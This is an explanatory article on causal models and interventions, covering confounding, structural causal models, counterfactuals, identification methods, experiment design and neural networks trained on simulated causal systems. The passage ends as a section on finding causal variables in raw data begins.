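# Causal world models and how AI systems learn about interventions

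## What is a causal model, and how does acting differ from observing?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system affect one another. It can be used to work out what would happen if somebody changed one of those parts, whereas a purely statistical model describes only how often things occur together. Epidemiologists use causal models to estimate the effects of drugs, and economists use them to estimate the effects of taxes and training programmes. They matter for AI because many AI systems learn from records of what happened and then have to choose what to do.

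Observing a variable means noting the value it takes on its own, while intervening means setting or altering that value from outside. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a game in which someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. A player who observes a sum of 2 knows that the difference is 0, because both dice must show a one. If the person reporting the results instead writes down a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 is 1/6, the same as before any report.

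Statisticians write P(Y = y | X = x) for the probability that Y equals y among the cases where X happens to equal x. They write P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for the probability that Y equals y when someone intervenes to set X to x. In the dice game, P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. The doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. For 1,000 patients the records look like this:

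| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild | Untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Severe | Treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe | Untreated | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Of the 500 treated patients, 290 (58%) recover, compared with 350 (70%) of the 500 untreated patients. But the treatment raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% among mild patients and from 30% to 50% among severe ones, so it would be a mistake to look only at the overall rates and advise against it. If the doctors treated all 1,000 patients, 450 mild and 250 severe patients would recover, or 70% in total. If they treated nobody, 400 mild and 150 severe patients would recover, or 55%.

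Severity influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Such a common cause is called a confounder, and it makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other. In this hospital, even a useless drug would look harmful. If 80% of mild patients and 30% of severe patients recovered with or without the drug, 40% of the treated would recover, compared with 70% of the untreated.

Confounding can also make the worse of two treatments look better. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians reserve the better treatment for the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recovers on either treatment. If 30% of all patients would recover on the worse treatment and 40% on the better one, the clinic's records will show 37.5% recovering on the worse treatment and none on the better one. Age is a latent variable here, meaning that it affects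 the system but the data do not directly record it, so nobody can split the clinic's records by age as the table above splits the hospital's by severity.

### Bayesian networks and causal Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network consists of a directed graph without cycles and a probability table for each variable given its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing straight into it. Graph and tables together define a joint distribution, that is, a probability for every combination of values:

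P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable Vᵢ. In the hospital example, the graph has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery and from treatment to recovery. The probability that a patient is severe, gets the treatment and recovers is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the 200 patients in the table.

This definition doesn't require the arrows to follow causes. We can reverse the arrow between severity and treatment and fill in the tables from the same records, in which half the patients get the treatment, 80% of the treated are severely ill, and 20% of the untreated are. The new network gives exactly the same probability for every combination of values. It therefore describes the records just as well, but if its arrows were read as causes, it would mean that the treatment makes people severely ill.

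In a causal Bayesian network the arrows show direct causes, so that the network also gives the distribution after any intervention. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, state the condition exactly. A Bayesian network is causal if the result of every intervention do(X = x), on one variable or several, follows from the truncated factorisation formula:

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taking the product over every variable Vᵢ outside X, if v agrees with x

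P(v | do(x)) = 0 otherwise

In words: delete the factor for whatever somebody has set, and keep all the other factors as they were. Once the hospital's managers order treatment for everyone, the table P(treatment | severity) no longer describes anything, so it drops out. What remains is P(severity) × P(recovery | severity, treated). Summing over severity gives

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

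The observed rate is an average of the same two recovery rates, but the weights come from the mix of severity among the patients who actually got the treatment: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The difference between 58% and 70% is due entirely to those weights.

With the arrow reversed, the formula gives 58%, because treatment has no parents in that network and deleting its factor leaves P(severity | treated) in place. The two networks therefore give different predictions for treating everyone, but more observational data could not show which network is right. Choosing between them requires either outside knowledge, for instance that nurses grade severity before the doctor prescribes, or an intervention. A randomised trial assigns treatment by coin flip instead of by the doctors' judgement. Both arms then have the same mix of severe and mild patients, and comparing them directly shows 70% against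 55%.

All this assumes that an intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the rest alone. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call this assumption autonomy or modularity in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the field's main frameworks, and warn that it can fail because a treatment may change how patients behave or how staff measure the outcome. In the hospital, treating twice as many people with the same number of nurses might lower both the 90% and the 50%. The intervention also has to be well defined. "The effect of obesity on heart disease" is a standard example that does not meet this requirement, since a person can reach a given body weight through diet, surgery or illness, with different consequences for the heart.

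### Structural causal models

A probability table gives the share of severe untreated patients who recover, but it is silent on what settles the matter for a particular patient. A structural causal model (SCM) goes down to that level. It is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, where the noise stands for everything the model leaves out. One SCM for the hospital draws three independent random numbers between 0 and 1 for each patient, N₁, N₂ and N₃, and applies these rules:

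- The patient is severe if N₁ is below 0.5, and mild otherwise.
- The patient gets the treatment if N₂ is below 0.8 (for a severe patient) or below 0.2 (for a mild one).
- The patient recovers if N₃ is below the recovery rate that the table lists for that severity and treatment.

The rules are deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the noise. Running them for a large number of patients reproduces the proportions in the table. To represent an intervention, we replace the rule for treatment with the fixed value "treated" and leave the other rules and the noise unchanged. 70% of patients then recover, which matches the result from the truncated factorisation formula.

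Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, require the noise terms in an SCM to be independent, whereas Bareinboim and colleagues allow several equations to share noise. Shared noise is one way to represent a latent confounder. In Park and Lee's clinic example, the patient's age is a single random number that enters the equations for both treatment and recovery.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

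Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to develop this mathematics, sorts questions about a system into three levels, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) calls association, intervention and counterfactual. A question about association is how likely recovery is among the patients who got the treatment, and the answer is 58%. A question about intervention is how likely recovery would be if the doctors treated everyone, and the answer is 70%. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as whether the treatment would have worked for a severe patient who went untreated and did not recover.

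Counterfactuals take into account what actually happened, which can completely change the answer. Wang and colleagues repeat an example from a textbook by Jonas Peters and colleagues, in which a player is offered $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, calls heads and loses. Before the flip, calling heads and calling tails were worth the same. Given how the coin landed, calling tails would have been worth $10,000 more. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) shows that the distinction also matters for machines that act, using the example of a vehicle. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a question about an intervention, while whether the hard braking prevented the accident is a counterfactual question.

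An SCM answers such questions by a fixed procedure, which *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) sets out for self-driving cars. First, we work out what the noise could have been, given what happened, a step called abduction. Then we replace the action and run the same equations forward. For the severe patient who went untreated and did not recover, N₃ must have been between 0.3 and 1. With the treatment, the patient would have recovered if N₃ was below 0.5. The interval from 0.3 to 0.5 is 0.2/0.7 of the possible range, so the chance that the treatment would have worked is about 29%.

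That figure depends on a detail the records contain no information about. The SCM compares the same random number, N₃, with a threshold whether or not the patient gets the treatment, so N₃ acts as a kind of general resilience. Suppose instead that one random number determines whether the patient would recover untreated, and a second, independent number determines whether the patient would recover with treatment. Every rate in the hospital's table stays the same, and so does the expected result of every trial that assigns patients to treatment or no treatment. But the patient's failure to recover untreated is no longer evidence about the second number, so the answer rises to 50%.

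It can be even higher if the patients who would do worst untreated respond best to the drug. The table below compares the possibilities for severe patients. "Helped" means a patient would recover only with the treatment, and "harmed" means a patient would recover only without it.

| How the noise links the two outcomes | Helped | Harmed | Chance that treatment would have worked for this patient |
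|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Independent noise | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Opposite ranking | 50% | 30% | 71% |

The share of patients helped minus the share harmed is 20 percentage points in every row, which is the difference a trial would find between recovery rates of 50% and 30%. Every SCM that fits the hospital's rates gives an answer between 29% and 71%, so the experimental facts narrow the counterfactual to a range but not to a single value.

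De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, draws the same contrast using drug doses. In one model patients keep their rank when the dose changes, and in another the ranks reverse. Both models fit the results of a randomised trial, and De Lara concludes that picking one can be purely a matter of choice. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a trial finds that a treatment has no effect on survival. One model that fits the trial implies that a patient who took the treatment and died would certainly have died without it too, while another implies that the patient would certainly have survived. Bareinboim and colleagues also proved that for almost all SCMs, the facts at one level do not settle every question at the level above.

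Some statisticians take this as a reason to avoid counterfactuals. Philip Dawid called the untestable ones metaphysical and argued for restricting causal analysis to interventions. In the hospital example, that restriction would rule out a natural question, whether the treatment harms anybody. For severe patients, the answer is nobody, 15% or 30%, depending on the row of the table. Researchers also use counterfactuals to define fairness towards an individual and credit for an outcome. Experiments can test some counterfactuals. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives a complete procedure for deciding whether experiments can determine the probability of a given counterfactual, and Park and Lee study systems in which an experimenter can feed different values of the same variable to different mechanisms within a single unit. Experiments can't settle the question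 about severe patients, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same person.

### Origins

Most of these tools predate their use in AI. The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing path diagrams, in which arrows connect causes to effects, by 1921. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments. Each person has an outcome Y(1) with the treatment and an outcome Y(0) without it, but we can observe only one of them. Donald Rubin extended the idea to observational studies in 1974. In this notation, the question about patients like the severe one is P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0). Wang and colleagues point out that this quantity depends on how the two outcomes are related, which even randomised trials cannot reveal.

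Economists contributed the idea of representing an intervention by changing an equation. Trygve Haavelmo did this in 1943, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold named the operation "wiping out". When Pearl worked on Bayesian networks in the 1980s, he believed that probabilities could express all human knowledge, including knowledge of causes. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, Pearl says he got the key to his account from a slide that the philosopher Peter Spirtes showed at a congress in Uppsala in 1991, which illustrated how a causal diagram changes when somebody manipulates a variable. Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines later developed methods for inferring causal graphs from data. The truncated factorisation still has several names from this period. James Robins published it in 1986 as the g-formula, Spirtes and his co-authors call it the manipulation theorem, and Pearl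 calls it the truncation formula.

### Adding an agent

In the hospital example the interventions came from outside the model. To put the decision-maker inside it takes a few more terms. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and regret is how much less expected utility an agent obtains than the best possible policy would. Richens and Everitt write regret as

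δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

If a recovery scores 1 and a failure to recover scores 0, the best policy in the hospital is to treat everyone, which has an expected utility of 0.70. Under the doctors' present habits, 640 of 1,000 patients recover, so their regret is 0.06. An agent that assumed the raw correlation was causal would treat nobody, for an expected utility of 0.55 and a regret of 0.15.

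A distribution shift is a change in the environment between the data a system was trained on and the situation it is used in. For example, a second hospital might assign the same treatment by lottery and find that 70% of treated patients recover, compared with 55% of untreated ones. In the first hospital, treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones, so a predictor fitted there would get the direction of the association wrong. But among patients with the same severity and treatment, recovery rates are the same in both hospitals. A causal Bayesian network of the first hospital would therefore need only a new probability table for treatment to describe the second. Richens and Everitt model distribution shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data. They count replacing one probability table with another as an intervention, as well as fixing a value. They acknowledge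 that some shifts, such as a change in which cases get into the sample, do not fit this approach naturally.

A causal influence diagram is a causal Bayesian network with added nodes for an agent's decision and its utility. By convention, decisions are squares, utilities are diamonds and all other nodes are circles. In the hospital's diagram, treatment becomes the decision, and a utility node receives an arrow from recovery. The arrow from severity to treatment becomes an information link, which shows that the agent knows the severity when it chooses. Without this link, the agent would have to choose without knowing the severity. The decision has no probability table until someone supplies a policy. With a policy, the diagram is an ordinary causal model, and do(X = x) works as before. Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to determine which variables an agent has an incentive to influence.

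### World models, and an unrelated use of "causal"

In machine learning, a world model predicts how an environment will change, usually given its present state and an action. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that researchers use the term inconsistently. Traditionally it means an explicit model of P(next state | state, action), which an agent can run forward to simulate the results of a plan before acting. More recently, some researchers have extended the term to any internal representation that captures predictive regularities, even if nobody can run it forward separately from the rest of the system.

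A causal world model is a world model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the environment's variables. A model can make accurate forecasts without doing this. For example, a model fitted to the hospital's records to predict recovery from treatment alone will give a treated patient a 58% chance of recovery. That forecast is right under the present doctors, but it is the wrong answer for do(treat). Adding severity to the state corrects the prediction for treatment, but predictions for other interventions may still be wrong. If frailty, which nobody records, makes patients both more likely to be severe cases and less likely to recover, the model would still correctly predict the effect of treating a patient of known severity. However, it would overstate the benefit of a new drug that turned severe cases into mild ones, because the patients who took it would be as frail as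 before. A world model can therefore be reliable about the actions an agent usually takes and unreliable about other changes in the same environment.

The word "causal" has a different meaning in neural network design. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions. In causal attention, a mask removes later positions from each calculation. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) states that position j can influence position i only if j is no later than i. A footnote in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) attributes the name to the built-in assumption that future inputs should not affect past ones. The mask is needed because a model that has to predict the next token must not have access to it.

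A text can mention an effect before its cause, as in "she recovered because the doctors treated her". Causal attention lets the computation at "treated" use "recovered", but not the reverse.

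## When can the effect of an intervention be learned from observation alone?

To work out the effect of treating everyone in the hospital, we needed both the records and the knowledge that severity influences treatment, not the reverse. A smaller example shows how much that knowledge matters. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they match 80% of the time. Then both are 1 with probability 0.4, both are 0 with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.1.

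Suppose two binary variables, X and Y, each equal 1 half the time and agree 80% of the time. Three different causal structures can produce these data. If X causes Y, then Y copies X with an error rate of 20%, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8. If Y causes X, setting X to 1 overrides the copying and leaves Y as it was, so the probability is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if a hidden common cause drives both variables and neither affects the other.

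Other answers are possible if X affects Y and the two also share a hidden cause. In half of all cases X is already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and these cases contribute the observed 0.4. In the other half, we don't observe what Y would have been with X at 1, so these cases could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. The answer therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.9. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. This one is not identifiable, because they determine only a range.

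### Markov equivalence and the PC algorithm

With three or more variables, observational data can give some information about the direction of the arrows. Suppose one arrow connects X and Z, another connects Y and Z, and none connects X and Y. In the chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y, and in the fork X ← Z → Y, X and Y are correlated but become independent among cases with the same value of Z. In the collider X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent but become correlated among cases with the same value of Z. For example, a car needs both a charged battery and fuel to start. Across all cars, battery charge may be unrelated to fuel level, but among cars that fail to start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

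Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. This happens exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. The two chains are Markov equivalent, but they imply different effects of interventions. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, each variable in the chain copies the one before it, with some errors. If each copy is wrong 20% of the time, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.68 when the chain runs from X to Y and 0.5 when it runs from Y to X.

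Causal discovery algorithms try to recover the graph from data. One of the best known is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works as follows:

1. Draw an undirected line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either outright or among cases that share the values of some set of other variables. Keep a note of that set.
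3. Look for variables Z with lines to both X and Y but no line between X and Y. If Z was not in the set that made X and Y independent, point both arrows at Z.
4. Give a remaining line a direction if the other direction would create a cycle or a new unshielded collider.

We can add a fourth variable to the car example, whether the car moves, which depends on whether the engine starts. The algorithm then recovers the whole graph. Step 3 points the arrows from battery and fuel towards the engine, and step 4 points the last arrow from the engine to the movement, because the reverse would create a new collider. In the hospital example, the algorithm recovers no directions. Each pair among severity, treatment and recovery remains statistically dependent however we split the records, so every line stays, and all six ways of ordering the three variables remain possible.

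Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, attribute the Markov-equivalence limit to three assumptions. The Markov assumption is that each variable is independent of its non-effects once we know its direct causes. Sufficiency means no common cause is missing from the data. Faithfulness means every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel out.

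Faithfulness can fail in an ordinary-looking case. Suppose mild patients in the hospital recovered 65% of the time without treatment, instead of 80%. The overall recovery rate would then be 58% for both treated and untreated patients. The PC algorithm would remove the line between treatment and recovery, although the drug raises the recovery rate by at least 20 percentage points among both mild and severe patients. It would then point both remaining arrows at severity, wrongly implying that treatment and recovery affect how ill patients are. According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), methods that score whole graphs by how well they fit the data also recover graphs only up to Markov equivalence.

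### The causal hierarchy theorem

Such ambiguity is normal. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the result by Bareinboim and colleagues mentioned earlier, the levels of association, intervention and counterfactual almost never "collapse". For a given SCM, a level collapses to a lower one if every other SCM that matches the given one on all the lower-level facts also matches it on all the higher-level facts.

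We can represent each SCM over a given set of variables as a point in a finite-dimensional space whose coordinates are the probabilities it assigns to counterfactual events. "Almost" here means that the SCMs for which some level collapses take up zero volume in that space, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. Such SCMs do exist. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y always copies X, experiments determine every counterfactual about the two.

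For any SCM, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions, so the observational distribution alone never determines those effects. If the variables are correlated, a hidden common cause can account for the whole correlation in the second SCM. If they are independent, one can still affect the other. In one of their examples, treatment and survival are independent and half of all patients survive, yet treating everyone would raise survival to three quarters, because the quarter of patients whom the treatment would save never take it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion using different mathematics.

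But the theorem compares the true SCM with every conceivable SCM over the same variables, so an assumption that excludes some of them can make an effect identifiable. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their result as a general impossibility. Even without any assumption about the graph, observational data can rule out some answers to questions about interventions, such as 0.95 in the two-variable example.

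### Back-door adjustment

The most common way to learn effects from observation is to assume enough about the graph to adjust for confounding. The general form of the calculation we did for the hospital is the back-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Adjusting for Z, which may be a set of variables, is valid if Z contains no effects of X and blocks every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path is one that starts with an arrow pointing into X. A path is blocked if Z contains a variable on it that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. In the hospital example, severity meets both conditions.

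Adjusting for more variables can make the answer worse. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment hides the benefit. Adjusting for a collider can create a correlation between variables that have no effect on each other, as with the cars that fail to start.

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) states the usual assumptions in terms of potential outcomes. Ignorability means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is independent of how they would respond to it. Positivity means that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each treatment. If the doctors never treated mild cases, for example, the records would contain no recovery rate for treated mild patients. The treatment must also be well defined, and one person's treatment must not affect another's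 outcome. Ignorability is the weak point because it cannot be tested with the data.

The same conditions determine whether a world model's predictions are causal. Kori and Russo explain that a model learned from recorded behaviour predicts the effect of setting the action if the recorded actions were random, or if, given the state, no unmeasured factor influenced both the action and what followed. Positivity must also hold.

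### Front-door adjustment and instruments

An effect is sometimes identifiable even when the confounder is unrecorded. Suppose doctors prescribe a vitamin supplement mostly to frail patients, and frailty, which is not in the records, lowers the chance of recovery. The supplement affects recovery only by raising the patient's vitamin level. The level is adequate for 80% of patients with the prescription and 30% of patients without it, whether or not they are frail. Half of all patients get the prescription.

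| Prescription | Vitamin level | Share of that prescription group | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Adequate | 80% | 58% |
| Yes | Low | 20% | 38% |
| No | Adequate | 30% | 82% |
| No | Low | 70% | 62% |

Overall, 54% of patients with the prescription recover, compared with 68% of those without it. The front-door method splits the problem into two effects, each of which we can learn. Nothing confounds the prescription and the vitamin level, so the prescription raises the share with an adequate level from 30% to 80%. The vitamin level and recovery do have a hidden common influence, which runs through frailty and the prescription, but adjusting for the prescription blocks it. Averaging over the two prescription groups gives a recovery rate of 70% with an adequate level and 50% with a low one. Combining the steps, we get

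P(recovery | do(prescribe)) = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66

P(recovery | do(not prescribe)) = 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.56

So the supplement raises recovery by 10 percentage points, although the raw comparison made it look harmful. In symbols, with M for the vitamin level:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The method would fail if frail patients absorbed vitamins less well, or if the supplement also helped in some other way. Stith and colleagues note that researchers use the method much less often than back-door adjustment.

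An instrumental variable can also reveal an effect. It changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose a lottery gives some patients free access to a drug, and winning raises the share who take it by 50 percentage points and the share who recover by 5. Dividing 5 by 50 suggests that taking the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. This is the effect on people who took the drug because they won, and it assumes that winning put nobody off taking it. Without extra assumptions like this one, an instrument can generally only narrow the effect to a range.

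### Do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, covers graphs for which no ready-made formula is available. Its three rules allow us to rewrite an expression containing do() step by step. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give them in the following form, where each condition is one that we can check on the graph:

- **Rule 1, dropping an observation:** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y is independent of Z given X and W in the graph without the arrows into X.
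- **Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if the same independence holds in the graph without the arrows into X and out of Z.
- **Rule 3, dropping an action:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if it holds in the graph without the arrows into X and into those variables in Z that have no influence on W.

In the hospital example, ordinary probability theory gives P(recovery | do(treat)) as the sum over severity of P(recovery | do(treat), severity) × P(severity | do(treat)). Treatment does not influence severity, so Rule 3 reduces the second factor to P(severity). Severity accounts for all the confounding, so Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(recovery | treated, severity). The result is the back-door formula, which contains no do().

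Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that if the graph and the full observational distribution make an effect identifiable, some sequence of the rules expresses it in purely observational terms. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl reached the same result independently.

The guarantee does not extend to every combination of data sources. Kivva and colleagues describe a system with four recorded variables and one latent variable, where the researcher has separate data on three pairs of the recorded variables. These data uniquely determine the joint distribution of a fourth pair, but the rules cannot derive it. They compare this to polynomial equations of degree five, which have solutions but no general formula in radicals. So when a researcher combines several partial datasets, failing to derive an effect from the rules doesn't prove that it is unidentifiable.

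### Assumptions about the form of the equations

The methods so far need at least part of a graph. Assumptions about the equations can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow that patterns of independence do not determine. In an additive noise model, the effect Y is a function of the cause X plus noise N that is independent of X, so Y = f(X) + N.

If X is the roll of a die, N is 0 or 1 depending on a coin toss, and Y = X + N, then Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1 whatever the die shows, so the noise has the same distribution for every value of X. But X cannot be written as a function of Y plus independent noise. X must be 1 when Y is 1 and 6 when Y is 7, while for any value of Y in between, X could be either of two numbers. An analyst who assumes additive noise and no confounding can therefore conclude that X causes Y.

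This does not always work. If the relationship is linear and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed, the model fits equally well in both directions. The two-variable example at the start of this section is also symmetric, because each variable is a copy of the other with a 20% error rate. If the real mechanism does not add its noise in this way, the method can choose the wrong direction.

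### What experiments add

A randomised experiment on X measures the effect of X on Y without any graph, even with latent confounders. Predicting the effects of all possible interventions requires more, and researchers have worked out how many experiments are needed to find a complete graph. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) assume that there are no latent variables, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the sample. They also ignore sampling error by assuming that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent.

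If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables (when N is greater than 2), and in the worst case no strategy works with fewer. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. For 1,024 variables, that means 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

Testing many pairs of variables at the same time reduces the number of experiments needed. Randomising one variable of a pair shows whether it affects the other, but also removes any arrow pointing into the randomised variable. If the other variable doesn't respond, the arrow could point the opposite way or there could be no arrow. Observing the pair with neither variable randomised distinguishes these two cases. Randomising both gives no information about the arrow between them.

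We can label eight variables 000 to 111 in binary and run three experiments, one for each digit, randomising the variables that have a 1 in that position. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the two. Adding one round of plain observation brings the total to four.

More experiments are needed if each one can randomise at most k variables. When k is less than half of N, Eberhardt and colleagues give the number as (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂(k). For 64 variables and a limit of eight, that is 19 experiments, compared with 7 without the limit and 63 with one variable at a time. These figures are for the worst case, in which every pair of variables has an arrow between them. In sparser graphs, colliders often reveal the directions of some arrows without an experiment.

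Active methods use the results so far to choose the next experiment. In 2001 Kevin Murphy, and independently Simon Tong and Daphne Koller, proposed keeping a probability for each possible graph and choosing the intervention expected to give the most information. Suppose the two chains and the fork from earlier in this section are equally likely. Randomising Z identifies the right graph at once, because only Y responds in one chain, only X responds in the other, and both respond in the fork. Randomising X identifies the graph only if it is the chain X → Z → Y. If nothing responds, the other two graphs are still possible. Randomising Z removes all 1.58 bits of uncertainty and randomising X removes 0.92 bits on average, so the method would randomise Z. Some recent systems use a language model to choose the experiment.

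### Networks trained on simulated causal systems

Since 2025, researchers have trained neural networks to estimate effects directly from a table of observational data. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the first. Its training program generates a random SCM, draws an observational dataset from it, and simulates what happens to new cases when the treatment is set to a chosen value. The network receives the dataset, a new case and the chosen treatment, and learns to predict the outcome. After training on millions of such SCMs, it can estimate effects from a real dataset without further training. Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on a single graphics card.

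This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the simulator supplies the missing assumptions. In the example with 80% agreement, if X caused Y in half of the simulated systems that fit the data and Y caused X in the rest, a perfectly trained network would estimate P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) as the average of 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65. If X caused Y in 90% of those systems, the estimate would be 0.77. More data would not change either estimate.

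*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) restricts its simulator to systems that satisfy ignorability. With X as the treatment, this excludes reverse causation and hidden confounding, so the ideal answer becomes 0.8. According to Stith and colleagues, the paper also proves that the network's ideal estimate converges to the true effect as the dataset grows if and only if the effect is identifiable among the systems the simulator can generate. A third model, CausalFM, has separate versions for back-door, front-door and instrumental-variable problems.

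Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of simulated system, with 100 datasets for each. It was about as accurate as methods that had the true graph. A control network, trained on the same simulated systems but only to predict ordinary observations, did much worse at predicting the results of interventions. In the case with a hidden confounder, Do-PFN gave suitably wide ranges of possible outcomes and still predicted better than the other methods. Robertson and colleagues suggest that it picks up subtle causal traces in the data. The simulator uses additive noise, so these traces may be of the kind in the die-and-coin example. If so, they would help only where real mechanisms have a similar form. Do-PFN also did well on sales and law-school data, but the reference answers there came from models fitted to widely accepted graphs, not from experiments.

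Stith and colleagues compared the three networks with conventional methods on data from a study of job training. They used the participants' real records but simulated the earnings, so they knew the true effects. The table shows the error in the estimated average effect, as a percentage of the true effect, for two comparison groups.

| Method | Error, first group | Error, second group | Median running time |
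|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate models for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Reweighting people by their chance of treatment | 15% | 8% | not reported |

CausalPFN performed nearly as well as carefully tuned conventional methods in a small fraction of the time, whereas the other two networks shrank their estimates of the effect almost to zero. The benchmark guarantees ignorability, the same assumption built into CausalPFN's simulator. Jesse Cresswell worked on both CausalPFN and the comparison.

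A broader test had less favourable results. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, simulated 40 systems and gave each method different subsets of the variables, so that the same effect required a different identification strategy each time. None of the three networks was best in every setting. CausalFM did best in the instrumental-variable setting. In the back-door and front-door settings, the most accurate approach was to use TabPFN, a general prediction network, inside an explicit adjustment procedure.

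Jung and colleagues also changed the simulated systems to test whether the estimates would respond correctly. When they reversed the confounder's influence, CausalPFN's estimates shifted even though the treatment effect was unchanged. When they doubled the effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not increase enough. They also used real trials to test whether the models could estimate a treatment's effect on something measured before the treatment began, which has to be zero. CausalFM did well, but any model whose estimates lean towards zero has an advantage on this test, and CausalFM's estimates leaned that way on the job-training data.

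*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls the errors that arise when the simulated systems differ from the real one "prior-induced confounding bias". Stith and colleagues report that these errors may occur because the simulators generate too many systems with little confounding, and they provide a correction that users can apply to the estimates afterwards. Newer networks accept partial knowledge of the graph, or return a range when the effect is not identifiable.

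*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) proposes training on both potential outcomes of each simulated case. Noise shared by the two outcomes cancels out in their difference, so the network can learn the treatment effect from fewer cases. But the hospital's records and trials did not establish how the two outcomes are linked in real patients. Such a network's estimate of how many individuals a treatment harms therefore depends partly on the link its designers chose for the simulator.

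## How can an AI find the causal variables in images and other raw data?

The methods described so far start from a data table with a column for each variable, such as severity or treatment. A robot's camera supplies only pixels, and it makes little sense to ask what a single pixel causes. Kori and Russo use the example of a robot at a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal area. The useful variables are the position of each block and whether one leans on the other, and the robot has to work them out from images.

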